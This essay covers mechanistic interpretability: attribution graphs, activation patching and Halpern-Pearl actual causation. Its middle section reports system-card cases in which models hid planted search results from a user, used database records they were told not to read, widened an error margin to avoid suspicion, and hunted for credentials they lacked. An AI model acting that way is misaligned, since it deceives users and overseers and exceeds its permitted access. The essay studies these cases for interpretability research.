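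In other cases the graph is readable, but researchers still can't tell how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a man with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles to Haiku and asked which one symptom was worth asking about, and it chose chest pain. The graph contained features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Chest pain helps to distinguish the two, but the team could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared them in this way.

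More systematic tests support the graphs over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the stand-in and in the model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and the effects differed more in size than in direction. There is therefore little reason to trust numbers on a long chain of arrows, such as the 0.24 in the Australia example, until someone tests them.

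The tests are fairly easy to pass. Researchers usually change a whole group of features at once and choose the range of layers where the change has the largest effect. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze attention, so the tests can't detect effects that work by redirecting it. The way the intervention works also guarantees some agreement between the later features and the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which don't have this problem.

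### Why Haiku invented an answer about Karpathy

The clearest example of tracing a false statement involves names that the model does or doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues first asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is not a known athlete, and the model apologised and said it could find no record of a sports figure by that name. Without the chat format, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". We would expect a system that learned to continue text to make a plausible guess, so something about the model's role as an assistant must have prevented it from guessing in the chat.

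The graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features, which are active when the assistant questions a premise or lacks information. Features that respond to any chat between a person and an assistant activate this group directly, so declining is the default. Features for unfamiliar names activate the group further, and they too seem to be active whenever a name appears.

Haiku does answer when the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan. On that prompt, features for Jordan activate "known answer" features, which suppress both the "can't answer" features and the ones for unfamiliar names. An ordinary graph would not show this, because it includes only active features, and Haiku answers here because some features are inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found the inactive features by comparing the two prompts and including features that were active on at least one.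 This is encouraging for the Australia question, since anyone with a near-identical pair of prompts can make the same comparison.

The false statement came from a different question, which asked Haiku to name one paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. It said it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active for Karpathy, and none were active for Batson.

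The table gives the main interventions that Lindsey and colleagues made on these prompts.

| Question | Normal response | Change to the features | Response after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Names a seemingly random sport, such as chess |
| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Suppress "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
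| Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" | Still does not decline |
| A paper by Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | Makes up an answer |
| A paper by Karpathy | Names the wrong paper | Suppress "known answer" | Eventually declines |

The proposed explanation is that the model recognised Karpathy's name, and this familiarity switched off the default refusal even though the model didn't have the answer. The last row matters most because it reports a change in the false output itself. The evidence from the other prompts also supports this explanation, except for the third row, which Lindsey and colleagues report as unexpected.

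There are two reasons for caution. First, the interventions had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. They show that the features can control whether the model declines, but they are weaker evidence that the features' faint natural activity did so on the Karpathy prompt. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Second, the circuit explains why Haiku answered but not why it chose that paper. They suggest that a well-known deep learning paper was a sensible guess for a well-known deep learning researcher. This is probably right, but they interpreted the answer rather than tracing how the model chose it.

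This mechanism is unlikely to explain the Australia pair. The model recognises "Australia" and gives an answer in both prompts, so an explanation has to show why it chose one city over the other.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their examples come from these successes. They defend this selection on the grounds that the cases are existence proofs, like the first things biologists saw through a microscope, and that they fixed the names and groupings of features before measuring the effects of interventions. This is a good defence of the claim that such mechanisms exist, but it is of little help to an investigator, who has to explain whichever prompt went wrong.

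### Two answers in competition

Anthropic now uses these tools on episodes that nobody chose for their clarity, and it publishes the results in its system cards, which report on the abilities and safety of new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a behaviour that it calls "answer thrashing". While working out the area of a triangle during training, the model repeatedly calculated 24, the correct answer, but then wrote 48, which was also its final answer. Its output included the sentence "I keep writing 48 by accident" and eventually the suggestion that a demon had possessed it.

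Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, before any written calculation. It also used an activation oracle, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. When the oracle was applied to a token in the problem statement, its output described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48. Both results support the idea that the model had memorised 48 and recalled it when given the problem, while its written reasoning kept arriving at 24.

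Neither result shows where the memory came from. Anthropic explained that the answer key used in training was wrong for this problem, so the model had received a higher reward for 48. Anthropic does not describe suppressing the "say 48" feature to see whether the model would then write 24. The trace is a well-supported hypothesis about this output, but it lacks the kind of test that Lindsey and colleagues ran for the Dallas and Karpathy examples.

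Two months later, Anthropic revised the general explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reports thrashing in about 0.01% of training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than for Opus 4.6. Some cases involved variable names in computer code, where there was no wrong answer key. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour. The wrong key may still be the right explanation for the triangle, but it did not generalise to the whole class of similar outputs.

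The Opus 4.6 card also describes an investigation that is more impressive because the graph overturned the first diagnosis. Anthropic gave the model a math problem and a tool that returned 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active in the transcript, so the researchers considered whether the model was deliberately misreporting the result.

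The attribution graph suggested a more innocent explanation. The model had already calculated 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it reported the result, one mechanism drew on the tool's output and favoured 492, while another drew on the earlier calculation and favoured 491, and the second had the stronger effect. Deception features became active after the model had written 491, and the activation oracle described the answer as deceptive at that point. Anthropic concluded that the model had inserted the number without intending to deceive and only then registered the discrepancy.

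Someone who relied only on the deception features could therefore have chosen the wrong fix. The Australia pair may also involve competition between two answers, "Sydney" and "Canberra", each supported by different words in the prompt.

The tool case also bears on the objection about frozen attention. Anthropic made the graphs for this card with a newer kind of stand-in and a later method from its own research on attention, and its explanation is largely about which earlier text the model attended to. That is progress on the cases that Ameisen and colleagues could not explain. But the explanation identifies the two sources without showing why the model gave more weight to its own calculation than to the tool's answer.

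### Signs of concealment

Some investigations rely on the names of active features without tracing a path to the output, as in an episode involving Claude Opus 4.5. According to a blog post, *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025), Anthropic told the model that it could use a search tool whose results the user would not see, then planted fake results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model left out this news and told the user that interpretability research was making interesting progress. The post quotes the system card as calling this the "most concerning single example of deception-related behavior" observed during training.

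The omission has at least two possible explanations. The model might have been hiding bad news about its developer, or it might have judged the results to be fake and ignored them. Ignoring fake results is a sensible defence against prompt injection, an attack that plants misleading material in what a model reads. Anthropic analysed the model's internal features and concluded that the model seemed to represent the omission as concealment from the user. It called this undesirable even if the model was defending itself against an attack.

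Anthropic then had the model continue the transcript in other voices, including an outside analyst's. These continuations often identified the episode as a test. Most approved of the response as resistance to an attack, but 12 of 30 sampled analyses mentioned that the silence could be uncooperative or deceptive. The continuations show how the model assesses the transcript afterwards. They are indirect evidence about what caused the omission, because the tool episode shows that signs of deception can follow an output that had another cause.

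The Mythos Preview card describes a case where the timing of the features is more informative. An early version of the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted that answer without saying how it had obtained it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

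Anthropic found no worrying features active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it saw the answer by accident. Features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion were active while the model chose the margin of error. The internal evidence therefore suggests that the first step was accidental and the later one apparently deliberate. It adds less about the later step, because the model had already written out its reasoning about looking plausible. A separate test is needed to show whether such tools find more than a careful reader of the transcript would.

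An activation verbalizer, Anthropic's new name for its activation oracle, described the model's state in the same terms and produced a sentence about accidentally seeing the answer. Readers can easily mistake such sentences for the model's thoughts. Anthropic warns that the tool can make up details, and treats a concept as well supported only when it recurs, especially across several tokens.

Even a correctly named feature may not have caused the action it accompanies. In another episode, an early version of Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it lacked, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. When Anthropic reran the episode with the feature strengthened, the model searched less, often because it called the task unsafe and refused. Weakening the feature also reduced searching, because the model no longer considered looking in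 memory and tried ordinary methods instead. The same feature seems to lead the model to consider a risky action and, when strong enough, to prevent it.

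## The view that a cause must meet a formal definition

Activation patching and the tests of attribution graphs both assume that a component caused an output if changing the component changes the output. Lawyers call this the but-for test, because an act passes it if the injury would not have happened but for the act. A positive result is good evidence of a cause, but a negative result is much weaker evidence against one, because another component may have produced the same output in its place.

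Philosophers illustrate the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Her throw therefore fails the but-for test, even though it obviously broke the bottle. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the outcome and a backup that would otherwise have produced it has no effect.

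If language models contain backup components, someone who swaps one component at a time could miss the one that produced the false answer. Formal theories of actual causation try to prevent this by specifying what to hold fixed during the test. The most influential are the definitions that the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published in 2001 and 2005, which Halpern simplified in 2015.

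### Structural equations

All three definitions start from a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that the model explains. Halpern uses five variables for the bottle, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. ST and BT stand for Suzy's throw and Billy's throw, SH and BH for each rock hitting the bottle, and BS for the bottle shattering. Factors outside the model determine who throws, and three equations determine the rest:

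SH = ST

BH = BT and not SH

BS = SH or BH

The second equation contains the assumption that Suzy's rock is faster, since Billy's can hit an intact bottle only if hers has missed. Each equation works in one direction, like an instruction in a computer program. We represent an intervention by replacing a variable's equation with a fixed value and recalculating everything that depends on that variable. If we set ST to 0, then SH becomes 0, BH becomes 1, and BS is still 1.

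Halpern and Hitchcock (2010), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, answer the objection that it is circular to define a cause by means of a causal model. They reply that the equations describe what every possible intervention would do, whatever actually happened. The third equation, for example, holds even on a day when nobody throws anything. Which event was an actual cause, however, depends on what happened on the day in question.

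This framework fits neural networks unusually well. A language model's equations are the program itself, whereas the equations for a car crash have to be worked out from limited evidence. The calculation of a single token has no loops, so each intervention has exactly one result. Activation patching performs this kind of intervention by fixing one variable and recalculating the rest.

### Halpern's three conditions

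Under the 2015 definition, an event X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions.

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is another value x′ and a set W of other variables such that, if X had been x′ and the variables in W had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of the event meets the first two conditions.

In Halpern's notation, the second condition is

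(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ,

where M is the model, u stands for the outside factors, w lists the actual values of the variables in W, and ¬φ means that the outcome does not happen. If W is empty, this is the but-for test. Any single event that passes the but-for test is therefore an actual cause, and the definition adds causes that the test misses. The third condition removes irrelevant detail. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of a forest fire.

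To show that Suzy's throw was a cause, we put BH in W, which holds it at 0 because Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we then set ST to 0, SH becomes 0, BH remains 0, and the bottle does not shatter. No similar argument works for Billy's throw, because Suzy's rock shatters the bottle whether or not he throws, even if we hold other variables at their actual values.

Halpern points out that when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we appeal to the fact that her rock actually hit it and Billy's didn't. He uses this to justify imagining a situation that seems odd, in which Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and doesn't hit it. The imagined situation isolates the path by which Suzy's throw broke the bottle.

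The repair works only because the model includes BH. In a model with only the two throws and the equation BS = ST or BT, nothing distinguishes Suzy from Billy. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that a model of preemption needs a variable whose value would differ if the backup had been the cause. They compare this variable to evidence in court that a bullet entered from the left, where one suspect stood, and not from the right.

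### When either cause would have been enough

In other cases, called overdetermination, both causes take effect. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest, an arsonist drops a match there, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Neither event passes the but-for test, and holding other variables at their actual values doesn't change that, because the other source of fire is still there. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is the lightning and the match together, and each is only part of a cause. If the fire had needed both, each would have been a but-for cause and so a cause in its own right.

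Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the lightning alone is a cause even when the match would also have been enough to start the fire. Those definitions allow W to take values other than its actual ones, so we can imagine that the arsonist never dropped the match, and the fire then depends on the lightning. To keep this freedom from making almost everything a cause, both definitions also require that the outcome still happen when the supposed cause is in place and W has its imagined values, even if any of the remaining variables return to their actual values.

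The 2005 definition makes this requirement stricter because of an example in which a prisoner is shot. One man loads a gun for a second man, who doesn't shoot, while a third man loads and fires his own gun and kills the prisoner. Under the 2001 definition, loading the unfired gun is a cause of the death, because the death would have depended on it if the second man had shot and the third hadn't. The 2005 definition also requires the death to happen when only some of these imagined changes are made. If only the third man's action changes, the prisoner lives, so loading the unfired gun is not a cause.

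In another test case, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. The table compares the three definitions.

| Event | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzy's throw | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| Billy's throw | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| Lightning, when the match was also enough | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Loading the unfired gun | Cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
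| Antidote in unpoisoned coffee | Cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

The 2015 definition is easier to apply in network experiments because it freezes variables only at the values they had in the run under investigation, which a researcher can record in a single pass. The earlier definitions would also require a search over values that the frozen variables, W, never had in that run.

### A backup inside a network

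A small model shows how preemption could hide the cause of a false answer. Let P mean that the prompt mentions the Opera House, let A and B be two attention heads, and let F be the false answer, "Sydney". The equations are

A = P

B = P and not A

F = A or B.

Head A responds to the landmark, and head B responds to it only if A does not. In the false run, P and A are 1, B is 0 and F is 1. In the true run, all four are 0.

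If a researcher patches only A, setting it to 0 in the false run, B activates and the model still answers "Sydney". Patching only B changes nothing, because B is 0 in both runs. Removing the phrase about the Opera House changes the answer, so the researcher knows the phrase mattered, but patching the heads one at a time doesn't reveal any head that carried its influence.

Under Halpern's definition, head A is an actual cause of the false answer. If the researcher sets A to 0 and holds B at 0, its value in the false run, F becomes 0. In practice, the researcher records B's output in the false run and writes it back while swapping A.

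The same thing can happen when heads contribute by degrees, as real heads do. Suppose that A supplies the whole difference of 1.8 between the two Australia prompts, and that B, the backup, supplies 1.5 when A contributes nothing. Patching A alone lowers the logit difference from 0.4 to 0.1, so "Sydney" is still the likelier answer and A looks unimportant. If the researcher also freezes B, the logit difference falls to −1.4, the value in the true run, so B had been masking five-sixths of A's effect.

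The reverse swap makes A easier to find. If the researcher puts A's output from the false run into the true run, A becomes 1 and the model answers "Sydney". B doesn't affect the answer, because the prompt doesn't mention the Opera House. For this reason, Mueller recommends combining removal and injection, and would count a component as a cause if either has the expected effect.

However, injecting high activations into inactive components, as Mueller suggests, can show what a component is able to do rather than what it did. In this model, setting B to 1 in the true run also produces "Sydney", although B did nothing in the false run. The reverse swap avoids this problem because it uses B's actual value from the false run, which was 0. Swapping A alone produces "Sydney" under both preemption and overdetermination, but swapping B separately distinguishes them. Here, swapping B changes nothing.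 If both heads had simply responded to P, B's value would have been 1, and the swap would have produced "Sydney".

### Backups in real models

Preemption occurs in language models. GPT-2 solves the gift task partly with "name mover" heads, which copy the recipient's name into the answer. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes earlier research in which backup name movers became active only after researchers disabled the main ones. Other researchers found that later layers can compensate for a whole disabled layer, and they called this self-repair. Mueller treats both findings as preemption.

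*Slaying the Hydra* applies Halpern's idea to the search for circuits. Patching a main head and its backup together reveals their joint effect, and so does patching the main head while holding the backup fixed. But patching them together gives one number for the whole set, which doesn't show which heads carried the effect or how they depend on one another. The method therefore searches for which components to patch and which to hold fixed, using gradients to do this faster.

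There is less evidence of overdetermination. Mueller mainly worries that several neurons could push a later component to a level where further input makes little difference. Suppose two neurons each contribute 2 to a sum, and a later component outputs tanh of that sum, which is tanh(4), or 0.999. Removing one neuron gives tanh(2), or 0.964, a loss of about 3.5%. Someone who tests the neurons separately would conclude that neither matters much, even though removing both reduces the output to 0.

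Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy was known to be common, but the effects of several components usually add up, so each one makes a measurable difference. *Representation in large language models* (2025) goes further and calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, citing dropout, a training procedure that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't depend on any one of them. But the paper treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing, when a network can survive the loss of any one part even if the remaining parts are not each sufficient alone.

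*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) studies networks whose MLP layers perform explicit logical operations. Disabling a single unit changed the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. Disabling a block of units did more damage than their separate effects would suggest, which is a sign of redundancy. The paper attributes this to training spreading each feature across many units. It therefore recommends removing a feature from all of them at once, and warns against claiming that one unit caused a particular token. A unit's activity is better evidence that the network used a feature than that it needed that unit.

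*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) studies groups of neurons like those researchers report as circuits, testing every subset of each group in ordinary pre-trained models from three families. It concludes that disabling one component at a time can understate or overstate that component's role. It also cites a very small circuit in a large language model in which no single connection is indispensable.

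None of this establishes overdetermination in the strict sense. Preemption would explain equally well why no single part is necessary, since a backup would also make each part dispensable. To show overdetermination, a researcher would have to find two components that are both active on the same prompt and are each enough for the output without the other. The later evidence does make it unwise to treat a low score for one component as proof that it played no part.

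### Searching for the right combination

Both problems are hard to handle in practice because an investigator doesn't know in advance which components to change together or hold fixed. In a model with 1,024 heads, testing each head alone takes less than two minutes at ten runs per second. Testing every pair takes 523,776 runs, or about 15 hours. Testing every group of three takes about 178 million runs, or nearly seven months. These figures are for one position in one prompt and leave out the neurons.

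Preemption makes the search harder in theory, because for each head the researcher could freeze any of 2^1023 sets of other heads. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete. A researcher can quickly check a proposed set W, but no known method is guaranteed to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. Checking a cause made up of several events is harder still, because the third condition requires proof that no smaller group of those events meets the other conditions. Under the 2001 and 2005 definitions, the problem belongs to even harder complexity classes.

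These results are about the worst case, and some sets of components to freeze are much more promising than others. One option is to freeze nothing, which is ordinary patching. Another is to freeze every later component, which leaves only the head's direct effect on the logits. This needs one run per head and would find A in the small model, because B could not become active.

Freezing everything can also hide causes. If we hold A at 1 while removing the phrase, the model still answers "Sydney", and the phrase no longer looks like a cause. Freezing can likewise hide a component that works through two parallel routes, because the frozen route preserves the outcome. An investigator should therefore run both tests. If they disagree, the next step is to check a record of the patched run for later components that changed when the head was patched, since a real backup has to change its output to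 take over. Mueller similarly argues that preemption is easier to find than overdetermination, because researchers can disable the components they have already found and see what becomes active.

### Chains of dependence

Mueller also warns that one event can affect a second, and the second a third, without the first affecting the third, as in the example of the boulder that makes a hiker duck. Mueller cites conditions from Halpern's later work under which dependence does carry over. For example, it carries over if the first event can produce every possible value of the middle one and every route from the first event to the outcome passes through the middle one.

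A network rarely meets these conditions. Thousands of neurons jointly determine the value of a later one, so no single neuron can produce all of the later neuron's values, and information can reach the later neuron by many routes that bypass any one of them. The full running total after a layer is a bottleneck, but it combines all the information passing through that point, so it is hard to interpret.

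Keeping only the components that affect the final output can leave out part of the explanation. Mueller examines a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia-70M, a very small model. The circuit contained a layer 3 feature that favours the next number in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained what activated it. When Mueller measured effects on that feature instead of on the output, a chain of features appeared. Features in the first layer detected particular numbers, later ones detected sequences of numbers, and others detected increasing sequences.

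The new circuit also included features for citations in square brackets, which probably reflected the particular texts in the sample. Mueller recommends including some of these local causes and using more varied text to exclude accidental ones. That is good advice for explaining a general ability, but someone explaining a single output has only one prompt, and an accidental detail of that prompt may be what caused the problem.

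### The choice of variables

Formal definitions can handle simple chains like the boulder, but their results may change when the causal model becomes more detailed. *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021) gives an example with the same structure, in which Suzy throws a rock at a window, Billy blocks the rock, and the window survives. In a model with variables for the throw, the block and the window, the throw is not a cause of the window's survival, because the window would have survived without it.

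If we add a variable for the rock flying through the air, we can freeze it at its actual value, 1, and remove Suzy's throw. Billy then sees no throw and doesn't block, but the rock is still in the air, so the window breaks. Suzy's throw is therefore now a cause of the window's survival. Hitchcock derives this from the 2001 definition, and the 2015 definition gives the same result because the frozen value is the actual one.

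This is a serious problem for neural networks, because they have millions of intermediate values. Suppose that a head adds support for "Sydney" to the running total, a later head responds by cancelling it, and the model answers "Canberra". A researcher could freeze the first head's contribution while preventing the later head from responding, and so show that the first head caused the answer "Canberra", but nobody would find that explanation helpful.

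Grouping variables can change the verdict too. In the backup model, suppose we treat A and B as one variable, C, which is 1 if either head is active. Then C = P and F = C, so C passes the ordinary but-for test and there is no preemption left to explain. This simpler model is better for someone who only wants to know whether the language model relied on the landmark, but it leaves out the fact that matters most to someone who plans to disable a head, which is that one head backs up the other.

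Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that researchers should not expect to find one true way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study the same organism as molecules, cells and organs, and the best level depends on what they want to know. Interpretability researchers get finer or coarser features depending on how they train their tools. If Williams and colleagues are right, the same output may have several correct lists of actual causes.

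Halpern and Hitchcock accept this dependence and regard it as a strength. Once someone has chosen the variables, the equations are objective, because the world determines what each intervention does. The choice of variables reflects what people want to know. After a traffic accident, an engineer may blame the design of the road, a sociologist the pub near the highway, and a psychologist the driver's recent breakup. Each answer can be reasonable, and an appropriate choice of variables can represent it.

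Halpern and Hitchcock restrict which variables a model can use. The variables must allow independent interventions, so they can't stand for logically related events, such as saying "hello" and saying "hello" loudly. They should also be detailed enough to represent the relevant differences. Above all, the verdict about what caused the outcome should be stable. An opponent in court has good reason to reject a verdict that keeps changing as the model gains variables, but if it stops changing after a certain point, that is a strong reason to accept the model. Halpern and Hitchcock suggest that added detail matters mainly when it creates new paths between cause and effect, though they leave a full mathematical account to others.

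This reply is convincing but incomplete. Researchers can apply the stability test to a network by splitting head A into features, or tracing its effect through additional layers, and checking whether A still counts as a cause. The "Canberra" example would fail this test, because its verdict appears only after someone adds the right intermediate variable. But stability doesn't determine whether to cite A or the combined variable C, since each is a reasonable answer to a different question. Disagreements about causes often come down to disagreements about the causal model, as Halpern (2008) observes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, and the formal theory makes these disagreements precise without settling them.

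### The same equations with different verdicts

A deeper problem is that two situations can have identical equations and actual values while people judge their causes differently. Halpern gives another version of the antidote story, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added an antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The drinker survives. If we hold the poison fixed and remove the antidote, the drinker dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival. Most people would disagree, because the antidote only neutralised a poison that would not have been there without it.

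In another version of the rock story, Billy throws only if Suzy doesn't, and the window breaks if either of them throws. The equations are the same as in the antidote story, with Suzy's throw in place of the antidote, Billy's throw in place of the absence of poison, and the broken window in place of survival. Yet Suzy's throw clearly caused the window to break. No definition based only on equations and actual values can distinguish the two stories. The backup heads also have this structure whenever the prompt mentions the Opera House.

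Halpern and Hitchcock solve this problem by adding a ranking of situations from more to less normal. The test may use only imagined situations at least as normal as what actually happened. The antidote was the assassin's reason for poisoning the coffee, so poisoning it without the antidote would be very abnormal, and that situation can't be used to show that the antidote was a cause.

Some judgement of this kind is unavoidable for a network. The second condition allows any alternative value x′, and an activation can take an enormous range of values. A researcher could probably change almost any answer by setting one head's output to a huge number, which would make nearly every active head an actual cause. Taking the replacement value from a near-identical prompt avoids this. That is a reasonable choice by the researcher, but the equations don't require it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique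 and Transferable?* reports completely different conclusions about the same neurons depending on whether they were set to zero or given values from other prompts.

Normality also helps with omissions. Halpern and Hitchcock imagine a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a sick patient. Any of them could have cured the patient, but only one was assigned to the case, and we blame only that one. Many components could likewise have prevented the answer "Sydney" by adding strong support for "Canberra". It makes sense to single out one that usually does this on prompts about Australia's capital but did not here.

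This example uses a statistical norm, which researchers can measure. Halpern and Hitchcock also list moral norms, institutional policies, and standards of proper functioning, such as how a heart is supposed to work. These are harder to apply inside a network, since nobody assigned each head a function, but they matter more for causes outside it. For example, the natural cause is the model's weakness if a developer expects users to mention landmarks, but it may be the prompt if the instructions forbid irrelevant detail.

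The ranking may allow too much. Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that someone could reject any causal claim by declaring the situation it requires abnormal. This threatens the repair for backup heads, because freezing B requires a situation in which the prompt mentions the Opera House and both heads are silent, which the model never produces by itself. A strict ranking could exclude that situation, and A would no longer be a cause. Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer raise a more general objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They doubt that normality is clear enough to give objective answers, and argue that many of the problem cases come from causal models with too few or badly chosen variables.

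Nobody has found a definition that avoids all these problems. Hitchcock concludes that neither Pearl's definitions nor any later one perfectly matches people's judgements about actual causes. He suggests that the concept of an actual cause may be partly subjective, like justice, but that the causal structure underneath it is objective. We can predict what an intervention will do without agreeing on what to call a cause.

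In the backup model, every definition must be consistent with the same experimental results. Disabling A leaves the answer unchanged, disabling A while holding B fixed removes "Sydney", and putting A into the true run produces "Sydney". Calling A the actual cause fairly describes the false run, but it would be a poor guide to fixing the model. If a developer permanently disabled A, B would take over and the model would still answer "Sydney".

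## The view that the question always compares two cases

Halpern's definition identifies what caused "Sydney". The person with the Australia pair asked a slightly different question, why the model answered "Sydney" to one prompt and "Canberra" to the other. Many philosophers think this difference is important, because every outcome has a huge number of causes and a comparison picks out the few that answer the question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, reports that most researchers in the area go further and argue that every why-question contains a comparison, even if it is unstated.

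If the view that the question always compares two cases is right, nobody can explain a single output without deciding what to compare it with. Interpretability researchers make this decision whenever they choose a second prompt and a second answer for an experiment, and their choice can change what they find.

### Why P rather than Q

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton discusses a famine in India. A farmer blames the drought, while a member of the World Health Organization blames the government for not storing enough food. They needn't disagree about any fact. The farmer wants to know why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why it happened in India rather than in other countries that also had a drought.

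We can't always answer "why P rather than Q?" by explaining P and adding that P ruled out Q, because, as Lipton points out, P often doesn't rule out Q. We can ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, although Smith's illness did nothing to protect Jones. Even when only one of the two can happen, an explanation may answer the question for one Q but not for another. Steroids may explain why a sprinter beat a rival who took none, but not why the sprinter beat a rival who also took them.

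David Lewis proposed that we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a cause of P that would not have been a cause of Q. For example, Lewis visited Monash University rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. His wish to see friends doesn't explain the choice, since he had friends in both places. But if Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he chose Monash. It would still pass Lewis's test, because it wouldn't have caused a trip to Oxford.

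Lipton's alternative is the difference condition. To explain why P rather than Q, we cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening. Smith's syphilis is a good answer only if Jones didn't have syphilis, and the invitation from Monash is a good answer only if Oxford didn't send one.

In the Australia pair, the phrase about the Opera House meets this condition, because the shorter prompt contains nothing like it. The word "capital" appears in both prompts, so it doesn't meet the condition, even though it probably helped to cause the answer "Sydney". Without it, the model might not have named a city at all.

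Lipton admits that the condition is incomplete. It doesn't define what counts as a counterpart, and real cases usually differ in several ways at once, some of which favour P and some Q. This is a serious gap for neural networks, where almost every activation at the final "is" will differ at least slightly between the two runs.

Some philosophers hold that all scientific explanations are contrastive, and others that none are. Shan argues in *Contrastivism and Non-Contrastivism in Scientific Explanation* that this dispute is only about language. Someone investigating the Australia pair doesn't need to settle it, because the question about that pair states its comparison explicitly.

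### Foils and surrogates

The computer scientist Tim Miller expressed Lipton's idea using the structural equations that Halpern uses and distinguished two kinds of contrastive question. He illustrated them with a program that classifies insects.

Someone might ask why the program called an insect a bee rather than a fly. "Fly" is the foil, the outcome the person expected for that same insect instead. The answer pairs each feature value that helped cause "bee" with the different value that would have helped cause "fly". This insect has a stinger and four wings, and it would have needed no stinger and two wings for the program to call it a fly.

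Someone else might ask why the program called one insect a bee and another a fly. Now "fly" is a surrogate, a different outcome that did happen on a similar occasion. The answer pairs the features that helped to cause each label and keeps only those that differ. It is again that the first insect has a stinger and four wings, while the second has no stinger and two wings, but now the second insect is real. Both insects have six legs, so the legs are not part of the answer.

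In the Australia case, the foil question is why the model answered "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" to the longer prompt. The surrogate question is why it answered "Sydney" to the longer prompt but "Canberra" to the shorter one.

The Opera House phrase is a sensible answer to both questions, but the foil question allows many more answers. The model might also have answered "Canberra" if the prompt had asked for the seat of government, if one head had read from a different word, or if its training data had been better. Lipton explains that the foil question asks what would have been different earlier if the outcome had been different, and that there are usually too many possibilities for a clear answer. A real second case reduces the possibilities by holding fixed everything the two cases share, including similarities nobody has noticed.

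Lipton regards the real case as a substitute for a better experiment that we can't perform, comparing an instance with itself. We would like to see Smith without paresis, but we can only look at Jones. With language models, researchers can come closer to this experiment by rerunning the longer prompt with one head changed. They still have to decide what to change the head to, and the shorter prompt supplies a value.

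### All the differences at once

The backup model, in which head B responds to the landmark only if head A does not, is an example of how to answer the surrogate question for a network. The mention of the landmark (P) and head A are the explanation, because they helped to cause both answers and they differ between the runs. Head B is 0 in both runs, so it is not part of the explanation.

Miller proves that swapping all the differences between two cases also swaps their outcomes. The table shows what happens when some variables in the false run take their values from the true run.

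| Change to the false run | P | A | B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sydney |
| Set A to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Sydney |
| Set P to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Canberra |
| Set P and A to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Canberra |

Changing P and A together restores the true answer, as the theorem requires. Changing A alone does not, because B takes over. The theorem is about the complete set of differences, so a single difference may have no effect when changed alone. The theorem also doesn't imply that every difference is necessary. Changing P alone is enough, because A then changes with it.

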